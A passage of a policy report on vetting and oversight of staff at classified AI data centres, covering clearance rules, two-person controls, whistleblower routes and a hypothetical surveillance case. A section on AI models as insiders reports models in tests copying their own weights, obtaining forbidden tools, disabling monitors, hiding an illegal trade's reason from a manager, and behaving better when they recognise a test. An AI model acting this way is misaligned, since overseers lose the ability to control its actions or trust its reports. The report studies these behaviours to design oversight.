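| I. Psychological conditions | A condition that impairs judgement or reliability |
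| J. Criminal conduct | Offences, including some that never led to a conviction |
| K. Handling protected information | Careless or deliberate breaches of security rules |
| L. Outside activities | Work for a foreign government or company that conflicts with the job |
| M. Use of information technology | Breaking into or misusing computer systems |

A problem under one guideline does not automatically disqualify an applicant. The adjudicator considers how serious and how recent it was, whether the applicant admitted it and whether it is likely to happen again. An old debt that the applicant is paying off may not matter. But if doubt remains, the adjudicator must, under SEAD 4, resolve it in favour of national security, which usually means refusing the clearance. Agencies also differ in the risks they accept, so one may reject an applicant whom another would clear.

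The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees these rules. He is also to lead the Super Intelligence Force, and if it became a state AI project, he would be responsible for both the project and the standards used to clear its inspectors.

A secret clearance typically takes several months, and a top secret clearance with access to specially restricted intelligence takes six months to more than a year. These 2025 estimates come from *Building AI Surge Capacity* by LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law. A 90-day training run could end long before an inspector received a top secret clearance.

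If the agency refuses clearance, the engineer can usually appeal, but Walsh and colleagues note that procedures and deadlines vary between agencies. A 1995 executive order normally requires the agency to explain its reasons in writing, let her reply and let her appeal to a panel of at least three people. The agency head appoints the panel, and two members must come from outside the security field. Employees of defence contractors can instead ask for a hearing before an administrative judge.

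### Stricter rules for nuclear posts

People who work with American nuclear weapons need a security clearance, and under the armed forces' Personnel Reliability Program, a certifying official, usually a commander, must also find them reliable enough for the post. The official reviews each person's security file and work record and interviews them, while medical staff check their physical and mental health.

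The programme classifies posts by what people could do with their access. "Critical" posts, such as those of launch officers and weapons technicians, combine access with technical knowledge of the weapon. "Controlled" posts, such as those of many guards, involve access without that knowledge and require a less thorough investigation. A data centre could similarly distinguish a guard who walks past the servers from an engineer who knows how to copy a model's weights.

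A commander may also suspend someone from nuclear duty at short notice because of a strong painkiller, a divorce or a drinking problem, until the problem has passed. Staff must report warning signs in themselves and their colleagues. The Energy Department's version, the Human Reliability Program, covers sensitive posts at the weapons laboratories and factories. It requires yearly recertification, with medical and psychological assessments and random drug and alcohol tests. This monitoring catches changes that a background check would miss, but it also gives people a reason to hide an illness they could lose their post over.

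The two-person rule is a safeguard against unreliable people who pass every check. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or certain parts of one. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. A guard who does not understand a technician's work therefore cannot serve as the second person. Two officers in a Minuteman missile control centre must act together to launch, and a second crew elsewhere must normally do the same.

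However, people who work closely together may protect one another. In 2014 the Air Force found that about 90 missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known of the cheating and kept quiet. These were certified officers whose programme required them to report one another's failings, though the cheating did not bring anyone closer to an unauthorised launch.

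### What the government has offered AI companies

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA until 3 October to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships "may include" help such as sharing threat intelligence, improving data-centre security and "assisting with personnel vetting".

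Agencies do not have to offer help with vetting, and companies do not have to accept any help. In the published text, the president did not specify which employees the agencies would vet, what standard they would apply or what would happen to someone who failed. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may cover some of this.

Government help could be valuable because agencies hold information that companies cannot lawfully obtain, such as intelligence that a foreign spy service has approached an employee. But it could leave the employee worse off than an applicant for a clearance, because the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court and provides no appeal. An engineer who lost her post after an unfavourable check would have to rely on employment law or on whatever procedure her company offered.

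Congress has also looked at vetting for AI work. ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, describes a provision in an Intelligence Authorization Act for an "AI Security Playbook" that would cover insider threats, clearance decisions and the protection of model weights.

### What the SL5 Standard asks of staff

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026 that companies could adopt voluntarily, assigns every post to one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access at level 1 to custody of model weights at level 5. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's but checked only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. At levels 4 and 5, the company also interviews the employee and her references.

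Staff at higher levels have more obligations. From level 3, they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Level 4 staff must also give notice of travel, and level 5 staff accept restrictions on what they do after they leave. The company repeats its screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5.

The draft applies a version of the two-person rule to buildings and data. Only level 5 staff may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Two people, at least one of them a level 5 custodian, must also approve any operation on the weights. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them, so that neither half works alone. The federal security catalogue that the draft builds on suggests rotating the people who approve operations, to make collusion harder.

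The same catalogue warns that requiring a second approval can be dangerous when safety requires an immediate response. At a data centre, this means moving weights should take two people but stopping a training run should take only one. Hastings-Woodhouse's emergency stop, which one staff member can trigger through one point of contact, is consistent with that advice.

The escort rule would be awkward for an outside inspector. The draft uses the company's own level 5 in place of a government clearance, so even an inspector with a top secret clearance would need the company to vet her. Otherwise a member of its staff would have to accompany her throughout the visit and log everything she did. A law that created inspectors would need to override this rule or require companies to accept government clearances.

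The task force calls private vetting "inherently limited" in its draft. It leaves open whether companies can keep out spies from the most capable states without classified contracts, government information or new legal powers.

### Four roles under a technology control plan

A technology control plan is a written set of rules on who may access export-controlled technology. Defence contractors, aircraft makers, chip companies and universities have used such plans for decades, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that AI companies should adopt them too. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

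Under this approach, the amount of vetting depends on the harm a person could do with her access. The table applies the idea to four roles at a hypothetical AI company.

| Role | What she can reach | Checks before she starts | Controls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | Office systems, but no unreleased models | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people | Ordinary confidentiality rules |
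| Research engineer | Answers from an unreleased model, but not its weights | The clerk's checks, and a review of her ties to countries of concern | Logs of what she asks and what the model answers |
| Weapons-risk tester | Answers about cyber attacks or biological weapons, which may themselves be controlled | The engineer's checks, and a decision on whether she needs an export licence | Full logs, and no controlled work until any licence arrives |
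| Weights custodian | The weights themselves, and the power to move them | The tester's checks, a long questionnaire, interviews and a judgement based on SEAD 4 | Continuous vetting, and a second person for every transfer |

The review of foreign ties comes from American arms-export rules. Under these rules, nationality alone is considered a poor guide, so reviewers look for "substantive contacts": regular travel to a country of concern, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, business there, or other conduct that suggests a risk. An engineer who was born in Iran and left as a child might pass more easily than an American with undisclosed payments from a foreign state firm.

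An AI company has to keep a record of the questions put to its model and the model's answers, because the model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. A log of who opened each file, like the one an aircraft maker can keep for controlled drawings, would miss that information.

An inspector doesn't fit neatly into any of the four roles. She doesn't need to copy weights, so she wouldn't need a custodian's access. But the logs she reads would contain the tester's questions about weapons and the model's answers, so she would need at least the tester's level of vetting. If she could also halt a run, the company would want to know that no rival or foreign state could pressure her into doing so. A sensible design would let her read everything and halt runs, but give her no way to copy the weights.

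### Foreign-born researchers and California's disclosure law

A rule that admitted only US citizens would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. Just Security cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

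Neither figure measures the share of AI company staff who could not get a clearance. The first includes Americans who studied abroad and people who have since become US citizens, and the second covers researchers around the world. But both suggest that a citizens-only rule would deprive a large AI company of many of its staff. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control letter cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models.

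Chinese citizens face the greatest difficulty. Some exceptions to the export rules let nationals of partner countries see certain controlled technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers China. The company must apply for a separate licence for each Chinese employee and keep her away from the controlled work while it waits. The government's policy is to refuse licences that would give Chinese nationals technical data on weapons. Just Security therefore suggests excluding them from some weapons tests but not from access to models in general. This is much narrower than a ban, but it depends on the company knowing in advance which tests will produce controlled answers.

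Privacy law can also limit a company's checks on its own staff. Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background. The employer must tell that person in writing what the investigation covers, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report.

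Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that applicants' right to a copy of their assessment can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because companies should not show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. He has a point about real spies, who would learn what the company knew. But the right also protects honest applicants, who might find that an investigator had confused them with somebody of the same name.

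Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation on access. Congress could also override the California rules for a few defined AI posts. Either change would make it much harder for applicants to correct mistakes, so it would be fairer to add an independent reviewer who could see the file on their behalf.

### Bringing in cleared experts quickly

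If a model escaped or somebody stole its weights, the government would need experts within days. LawAI finds that most of the relevant specialists work outside government and that even the faster federal hiring routes it examined routinely take three to six months. Several rules make hiring them harder still.

- Citizenship. Only US citizens can normally hold a clearance.
- Drug use. Past use may disqualify candidates or discourage them from applying, especially in places such as Silicon Valley where it is more common.
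- Conflicts of interest. Many AI specialists own shares or options in their employer. Selling them for a few weeks of public service is unattractive, and restrictions after they leave could affect their next job.
- Hiring law. One scheme for borrowing staff excludes people from for-profit companies, which employ many of the experts. Another bars outside experts from doing work that regular employees already do.

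The conflict-of-interest rules are worth keeping for overseers, even though they slow hiring. An inspector with stock options in the company she inspects would lose money by stopping its most valuable training run.

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a reserve corps of specialists who would get their clearances in advance, train together and serve for short periods in an emergency. The June memorandum included a similar idea. It gave the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, 120 days to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. But it does not set the reserve's size, pay or rules on conflicts of interest. A reserve would also have to recruit people for both inspection and repair, since an engineer who is good at fixing a model is not necessarily good at auditing the people who built it.

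### How much can vetting catch?

Spies are rare, so even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a company employs 5,000 people, 5 of whom are disloyal. Its screen catches 80 per cent of disloyal people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of loyal ones, so it flags 4 disloyal employees and about 250 loyal ones.

Disloyal people caught: 5 × 0.80 = 4

Loyal people wrongly flagged: 4,995 × 0.05 ≈ 250

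The company would flag about 254 people, of whom four (roughly one in 63) would be disloyal, and would miss one other disloyal employee. If it dismissed everyone it flagged, it would lose about 5 per cent of its workforce.

If the people already flagged went through a second check that was equally accurate and whose errors were independent of the first, only about 12 of the 250 would be wrongly flagged again. But the second check would also clear some disloyal people, raising the average number who got through from 1 to 1.8. Real checks are unlikely to be independent, because a spy who prepares a convincing life story for the questionnaire will use it again in the interview.

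Nobody knows how accurate clearance vetting is, because nobody can count the spies it has missed. Martin and Mercer (2025) write in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* that there is limited evidence that many established personnel security practices work. Vetting may also have benefits that its accuracy doesn't measure. It may deter some people from applying, and it may uncover a debt or an affair before a foreign agent can exploit it.

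Several people did serious damage after passing the government's checks:

- Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia for periods between 1979 and 2001. He began about three years after joining the bureau.
- Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's senior Cuba analyst, spied for Cuba until her arrest in 2001. She had passed a polygraph test while doing so.
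- Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents in 2010.
- Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of secret files in 2013.
- Harold Martin, a computer specialist who worked for several agencies through contractors, kept secret documents and data at his home and in his car for years.
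- Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer networks for the Air National Guard, posted secret documents online in 2022 and 2023. Superiors had noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need, but did not stop him.

Millions of people have held clearances without misusing them, so these cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. They suggest, however, that spending more on the first investigation would not be enough. Hanssen changed after he was hired, and in Teixeira's case the warning signs appeared at work. Three of the six had technical computing jobs, where one person can often copy far more than the job requires.

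After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA announced a two-person rule for its system administrators. Such a rule can achieve more than another round of screening. In the invented example, 5 of the company's 5,000 staff are disloyal. If the company picked pairs at random, the chance that both people were disloyal would be 5/5,000 × 4/4,999, or about one in 1.25 million. The real protection would be weaker, because a disloyal custodian may need only a bored or badly trained partner. This is why the nuclear rule requires the second person to understand the task.

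### AI models as insiders

AI models with access to secret files do not go through a clearance process. Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argue that they should go through something similar. In tests, some models have tried to copy their own weights, obtained tools they were not supposed to use and tried to disable the systems monitoring them.

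Their proposal adapts the measures used for people to AI models. Instead of a background investigation, testers would try to provoke the model into misusing its access under conditions like those of its intended job. Continuous monitoring would report and block harmful actions, and further controls would limit the damage if a model evaded both the testing and the monitoring. The government would also define in advance which behaviours disqualify a model, and revoke the access of any model that showed one.

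Martin and Mercer reach a similar conclusion from the study of human insiders. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and observe that the definition still works if "person" is replaced with "entity". In one experiment they describe, a language model acting as a stock trader received an illegal tip. Its instructions showed that managers disapproved of insider trading, but it traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. They caution that this need not involve a humanlike intention to deceive. For security purposes, why the model behaved this way matters less than whether it will do so again.

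Pistillo and colleagues overstate the likeness between models and people when they call the risks from each "functionally indistinguishable". A model has no debts, relatives or foreign travel, so most of the data used in continuous vetting would be useless. However, testers can put a model through the same temptation thousands of times, which they cannot do with a job applicant. The results are less reassuring if the model can recognise a test and behave better during it.

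AI models can also be copied. Unlike two employees, who have separate histories and may notice each other's mistakes, two copies of one model are likely to share the same faults. An operator that let one copy approve a transfer of weights requested by another would formally follow the two-person rule but get almost none of its protection. A company may well use AI to read logs that are too long for people, but for the same reason, a copy of the model under inspection would be a poor choice.

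### Loyalty, skill and the willingness to object

Clearance vetting does not measure technical skill, and SEAD 4 was not designed to. None of its 13 guidelines covers whether an inspector could tell an approved training run from a forbidden one. *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a federal summary, describes one part of government vetting as a test of whether a person "obeys laws, follows workplace rules, and demonstrates loyalty to United States". The hiring office has to judge competence separately, and LawAI reports that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to do this quickly.

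The process can still reduce the number of skilled candidates. Rules on citizenship, foreign ties and drug use each exclude some capable engineers, and others take different jobs during the long wait. An agency may end up choosing inspectors from whoever already has a clearance. Many of them will have spent their careers in the armed forces, intelligence agencies or defence companies, and may see the site much as its managers do.

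Loyalty under SEAD 4 is narrower than obedience to a boss. The directive acknowledges that there is no positive test for allegiance, so adjudicators look for signs of disloyalty to the country, such as helping a foreign power. Criticising a programme or reporting a superior through approved channels does not count as disloyalty. An engineer who used lawful authority to halt a colonel's training run would be following the rules.

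An overseer who does her job well may look like a security risk. The federal catalogue behind the SL5 draft says that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime, and advises employers to watch for them. An inspector who keeps finding faults will probably have such conflicts. She also needs her clearance to keep her job, so she has a reason to avoid trouble even if nobody threatens to revoke it.

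Snowden is a hard case for any system that treats unauthorised disclosure purely as a failure of vetting. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had not authorised the bulk collection of telephone records he had revealed. Screening that excluded everyone like him would have protected many legitimate secrets but also kept an unlawful programme hidden for longer.

There is little direct evidence on whether people with security clearances are less willing to object than others. An agency could test candidates' willingness to object when it selects inspectors. It might give them training logs containing a hidden violation, have a senior officer tell them that everything is in order, and put forward for clearance only those who find the violation and still report it.

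## Who outside the command can hold a classified data centre to account?

Congress, inspectors general, government auditors, courts and journalists can hold a classified American data centre to account, but they usually need somebody inside to tell them where to look. Of the five, only a court can directly order a commander to stop, and only after somebody sues. Two newer bodies deal specifically with AI, one made up of defence officials and the other partly led by them.

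### Congressional committees

Members of Congress can see classified information without a clearance because they hold elected office, although their staff need one. The committees on the armed services, intelligence and spending can question officials in closed hearings, read the secret parts of the budget and subpoena documents and witnesses. If an official defies a subpoena, the committee has to either bring a slow civil suit or ask the Justice Department to prosecute. Congress's power over money is stronger, since it can forbid the armed forces to spend anything on a programme.

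Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. The majority party controls committee subpoenas, so from January 2027 President Trump's opponents will decide whom the committees summon. Passing new laws will be harder, because overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

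Secrecy can limit knowledge of a programme to a handful of legislators. The defence secretary must report to the defence committees every year on special access programmes, which are restricted to a short list of cleared people. He must also notify the committees and wait 30 days before starting a new programme. But he may withhold details of an especially sensitive programme from the full committees and brief only the chair and senior minority member of each.

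A similar rule applies to covert action, meaning operations in which the government intends to hide its role. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may notify only eight members of Congress, known as the "Gang of Eight": the two parties' leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

Legislators in such a small group can do little with what they learn. After a 2003 briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without consulting his staff, which the secrecy rules prevented. A legislator who had to judge an AI training run alone would be in a worse position.

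Automatic notices help because legislators do not have to guess what to ask. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes one in the annual defence policy act for fiscal year 2026. When the department waives its policy on autonomous weapons, it must tell the defence committees within 30 days, in an unclassified document that gives its reasons. No comparable rule appears to apply when an army changes what it does with its share of a data centre. Garamendi's defeated amendment would have required a yearly report on military uses, but that is too slow to catch a task that lasts a month.

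### Inspectors general and the dismissals of January 2025

The defence department's inspector general can read the department's records and subpoena documents and witnesses from outside the government. The inspector general can also refer a suspected crime to prosecutors or recommend that a commander stop an activity, but cannot give the commander an order.

To protect national security, the defence secretary can block an inspector general's audit or investigation that involves intelligence, sensitive operational plans or certain other secret matters. Much of the work in a classified data hall would qualify. The inspector general must then tell committees in Congress within 30 days, and the secretary has another 30 days to explain the decision. Congress would therefore learn that the secretary had blocked an inquiry, though perhaps not what it would have found.

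On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the defence department. They received identical two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities" (AccessWDUN, 2025), and only two cabinet agencies kept their inspectors general. Trump gave Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor the specific reasons for each removal that the Inspector General Act required.

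Storch and seven others sued. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that the president had broken the act, according to The Washington Times (2025). But she refused to reinstate them because they could not show irreparable harm. If she had, the president could have given proper notice and dismissed them again a month later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her as saying that being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* still listed the case as ongoing in August 2026.

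Reyes's reasoning is sound as far as the plaintiffs' jobs are concerned, but thirty days' notice would have let congressional committees question the inspectors general about unfinished investigations while the inspectors still had access to the files.

Congress may be able to protect an AI inspector better than this. In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court reinforced the president's power to remove the most senior officials. But on 10 November 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld a law that protects the director of Voice of America, a government-funded broadcaster. The law requires an advisory board to approve his removal, and the board could not do so because President Trump had dismissed six of its seven members. RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit* (2026) explains the judges' reasoning that the president keeps enough control because he can replace the board. Congress could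 likewise require a board's approval to remove an inspector at a data centre. A president could still remove her by filling the board with allies, but the Senate would have to confirm them first.

### Congress's auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. The president cannot dismiss its head, the comptroller general, who serves a 15-year term. The GAO has a legal right to most agency records, and some of its staff hold clearances. It can sue an agency that refuses to hand records over, but not for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In 2002 a judge dismissed its suit for the records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the comptroller general had no standing to bring it.

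GAO auditors would be well suited to checking whether the Army received the computing that a tenant at Fort Bliss owed it, or whether the land was worth more than that computing. They usually start an audit when a congressional committee asks for one and take months to report, so they could explain a misuse of the chips afterwards but would seldom interrupt it.

### Courts and the state secrets privilege

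People who sue over secret surveillance must first show that it affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by lawyers, journalists and campaigners, by five votes to four, because they could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their messages. A few months later, Snowden leaked a court order that made one telephone company hand over its customers' records. Customers of that company could then show that the surveillance programme covered them, and they won the 2015 ruling against the programme.

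Even a plaintiff with such proof may lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the procedure in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The head of the department must consider the matter personally and make a formal claim. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger of exposing a secret, sometimes without looking at the evidence. If the claim succeeds, the case continues without that evidence, but the judge dismisses it if neither side can argue it properly or if a trial would risk revealing the secret.

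*Reynolds* shows the risk of trusting the government's description of a document it wants to withhold, though judges have good reason to be cautious about defence secrets. Three widows sued over the crash of a military aircraft that was testing secret equipment, and the Air Force refused to release its accident report. The justices accepted the Air Force's secrecy claim without reading the report. The Air Force declassified the report decades later, and it described poor maintenance and contained little about the equipment.

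The privilege can also protect a contractor, although only the government may claim it. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted six to five to dismiss a suit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary accused of arranging flights for secret CIA prisoners. A company that did unlawful work for the army could therefore escape a trial because the work was secret. The government can still prosecute its own officials, using a separate procedure for classified evidence, but prosecutors answer to the president.

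### The press

Journalists have no right to enter a classified site and no power to compel an answer, but they can usually publish what they learn. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused, by six votes to three, to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Journalists' sources have much less protection. An official who gives a reporter classified defence information can go to prison under the Espionage Act, even if the information exposes a crime. A federal court can also order the reporter to testify about the source.

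Press reports can have quick results when another organisation can act on them. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew services from Unit 8200, a month after an investigation by *The Guardian* and two Israeli news outlets. No Israeli or American court had ordered it to do so. Microsoft said it had checked its business records, without reading the unit's data, and had found evidence that supported parts of the story.

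### How a cleared employee can report wrongdoing

An employee who sees a crime at a classified site may report it only to people authorised to receive the secrets involved. Her manager is usually one of them, and so is the inspector general.

Intelligence staff have a formal four-step route for reporting to Congress an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of the law in an intelligence activity.

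1. The employee reports the matter to an inspector general, through a secure channel.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency or, in the case of the inspector general for all the intelligence agencies, to the director of national intelligence. That person has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
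4. If the inspector general does not find the report credible, the employee may go to the committees herself, after telling the inspector general and following the agency's directions on how to do so securely.

The third step depends on the official forwarding the report. In August 2019 an intelligence officer reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it after the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Congress learned that the complaint existed from the inspector general, but its committees did not receive it until 25 September, more than three weeks late.

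The law bars employers from punishing people for reporting through these channels, including by revoking their security clearances. The remedy available to a person who is punished depends on who employs them.

| Employee | Main protection | Who decides whether there was retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier | Military Whistleblower Protection Act | An inspector general investigates, and officials in the soldier's own service decide on a remedy |
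| Civilian official outside intelligence | Whistleblower Protection Act | An independent board, with appeal to a federal court |
| Intelligence official, or contractor's employee on intelligence work | A separate intelligence law | The agency and inspectors general, with no ordinary right to sue |
| Defence contractor's employee on other work | Section 4701 of Title 10 | The inspector general and then the department; after about seven months the employee can sue |
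| Employee of a company that only rents commercial chips on the base | No federal law specifically for AI staff; a California law protects some safety staff | Usually a state court |

A contractor's engineer can therefore have a better remedy than an intelligence official, but only if her work has nothing to do with intelligence. If the army moves an intelligence task into her data hall, she may lose the right to sue if she is punished for reporting it.

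Intelligence staff can sometimes rely on their agency's rules when they face dismissal. Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court held that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to offer employees the reassignment and appeal rights in the agencies' dismissal procedures. Those employees had worked on diversity programmes and were not whistleblowers. The court did not give them a right to keep their jobs.

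The contractor law has another weakness for AI work. It protects a report about a breach of law connected with the contract, but a report about safety must show a "substantial and specific danger". An engineer who thinks a model might escape may not be able to show anything so definite. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Congress may be open to such a change, since 80,000 Hours sees signs of large majorities in both parties for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies.

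### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress created the AI Futures Steering Committee in section 1535 of the same defence act that requires notice of autonomous-weapons waivers. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff jointly head it, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The other members are senior officers from each service, under secretaries and other department officials. The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist now, including safeguards against misuse and ways for people to override the systems. It must report to Congress's defence committees by 31 January 2027, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee closes at the end of 2027.

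*The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) presents the committee as a way for Congress to build oversight into the department's expansion of computing. This gives the committee too much credit, because every member belongs to the department and the committee has no power to inspect a site or stop a task. It also has no staff or budget of its own and need only meet every three months. Basumallik and colleagues warn that its busy members may hand the work to subordinates who will settle for a report that does only what the law literally requires.

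The department had until 1 April to set up the committee, but as of 30 June 2026 there was no public evidence of whether it had met the deadline. The law does not require an announcement. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. By early December, the committee did not appear to have published anything.

A separate team under section 1533 of the act will assess the department's AI models, but it has until January 2028 to finish. Its mandatory assessments cover only "major" systems, which have at least 500 users a year in the department and are not purely for research. Basumallik and colleagues point out that this could leave out powerful systems with few users.

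### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a temporary task force, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hegseth is also a member, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

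The AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), starting a 120-day period that ends around 12 February 2027. Hindustan Times reports that the task force's findings, which go to the president and Wiles, should cover civil liberties as well as cybersecurity, model standards and the effects of too much regulation. The charter also proposes studying whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches.

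By early December the public had seen statements and meeting summaries, but no findings. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the force's leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", though they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting. Michael is designing a system for companies to warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", in the words of a White House summary quoted in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary practices for handling incidents that three agencies, including the NSA, published the day after the meeting. These practices did not come from the force itself.

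The companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors for model safety by the end of the year. A committee of each company's board will aim to review compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Clayton wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*). So far he has applied that idea to companies. The task force first took up an incident that Anthropic had disclosed itself, in which a model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website. None of the announced measures would make an army tell anyone outside the government what it does with a company's chips or models. Senator Mark Warner complained in October that nobody knew what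 authority Clayton's new role carried (MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*).

Michael's position is particularly awkward because he would receive companies' warnings and advise on safeguards while supervising a team whose job is to speed up the military's adoption of AI. His post gives him a seat on the AI Futures Steering Committee. His office also contains the "barrier removal SWAT team", which can waive requirements that are not in statute if they slow adoption, according to an article from the War Department, as the administration now calls the defence department. Hegseth named testing and evaluation among the areas with barriers to remove.

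### A surveillance task at Camp Harrow

Suppose an army intelligence unit controls the secret hall at Camp Harrow, and the company's cleared engineers keep its 10,000 chips running. A colonel tells them to assign 500 chips to a job labelled "language test", which actually runs a model over the private messages of Americans who campaign against the base. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires a court order to intercept those messages, and the colonel does not have one. About 40 people use the results.

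On the tenth day an engineer repairing a fault sees the messages and reports the job to the inspector general for the intelligence agencies.

| When | Who learns of it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The colonel's analysts; the company's scheduling staff, who see only a label and a number of chips | The analysts can refuse an unlawful order; the schedulers have no reason to object |
| Day 10 | The engineer and the inspector general | The inspector general can alert the defence secretary, who can stop the job that day |
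| By day 31 | The director of national intelligence, then the intelligence committees | The director can warn the secretary or the president; the committees can demand answers and threaten the unit's budget |
| Months later | The GAO, if a committee asks | Its auditors can establish how long the job ran and what it cost |
| Years later, or never | The campaigners, and a court if they sue | A judge can order the surveillance to stop, unless the state secrets privilege ends the case |

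A journalist could learn what the colonel was doing at any point, but probably only if somebody broke the law by telling her. The secret court that approves surveillance would not know, because the colonel never applied to it. The section 1533 team would have no duty to assess a system with only 40 users. Michael's reporting system would probably miss it too, because the model did what its user asked and nobody broke in.

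The fastest remedy depends on the defence secretary, so this timetable works only if the colonel acted without his approval. If the secretary had ordered the surveillance, he could block an inquiry by his own department's inspector general. He could not block one by the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, but the director of national intelligence could, and the president could dismiss either inspector general after 30 days' notice. The committees would probably still find out, but cutting off the money would take time, and the president could veto the bill.

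The company could act sooner. Its managers could refuse to run the job once they understood it, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. The company would then risk losing the contract and, after the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic, being designated a supply-chain risk. But the managers might not understand the job unless the engineer could lawfully tell them what she had seen, and a special access programme could exclude them from the people allowed to know.

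Discovery in this case depended on a fault on the tenth day that gave an honest engineer a reason to look. Congress could require the operator to send the inspector general a daily record of every job in the hall, with its stated purpose, the data it used and the officer who approved it. The colonel could still lie about the purpose, but an auditor with technical training might ask on the second day why a language test needed 500 chips and a feed of intercepted messages.

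## Can overseers be independent when the agency they oversee controls their clearance?

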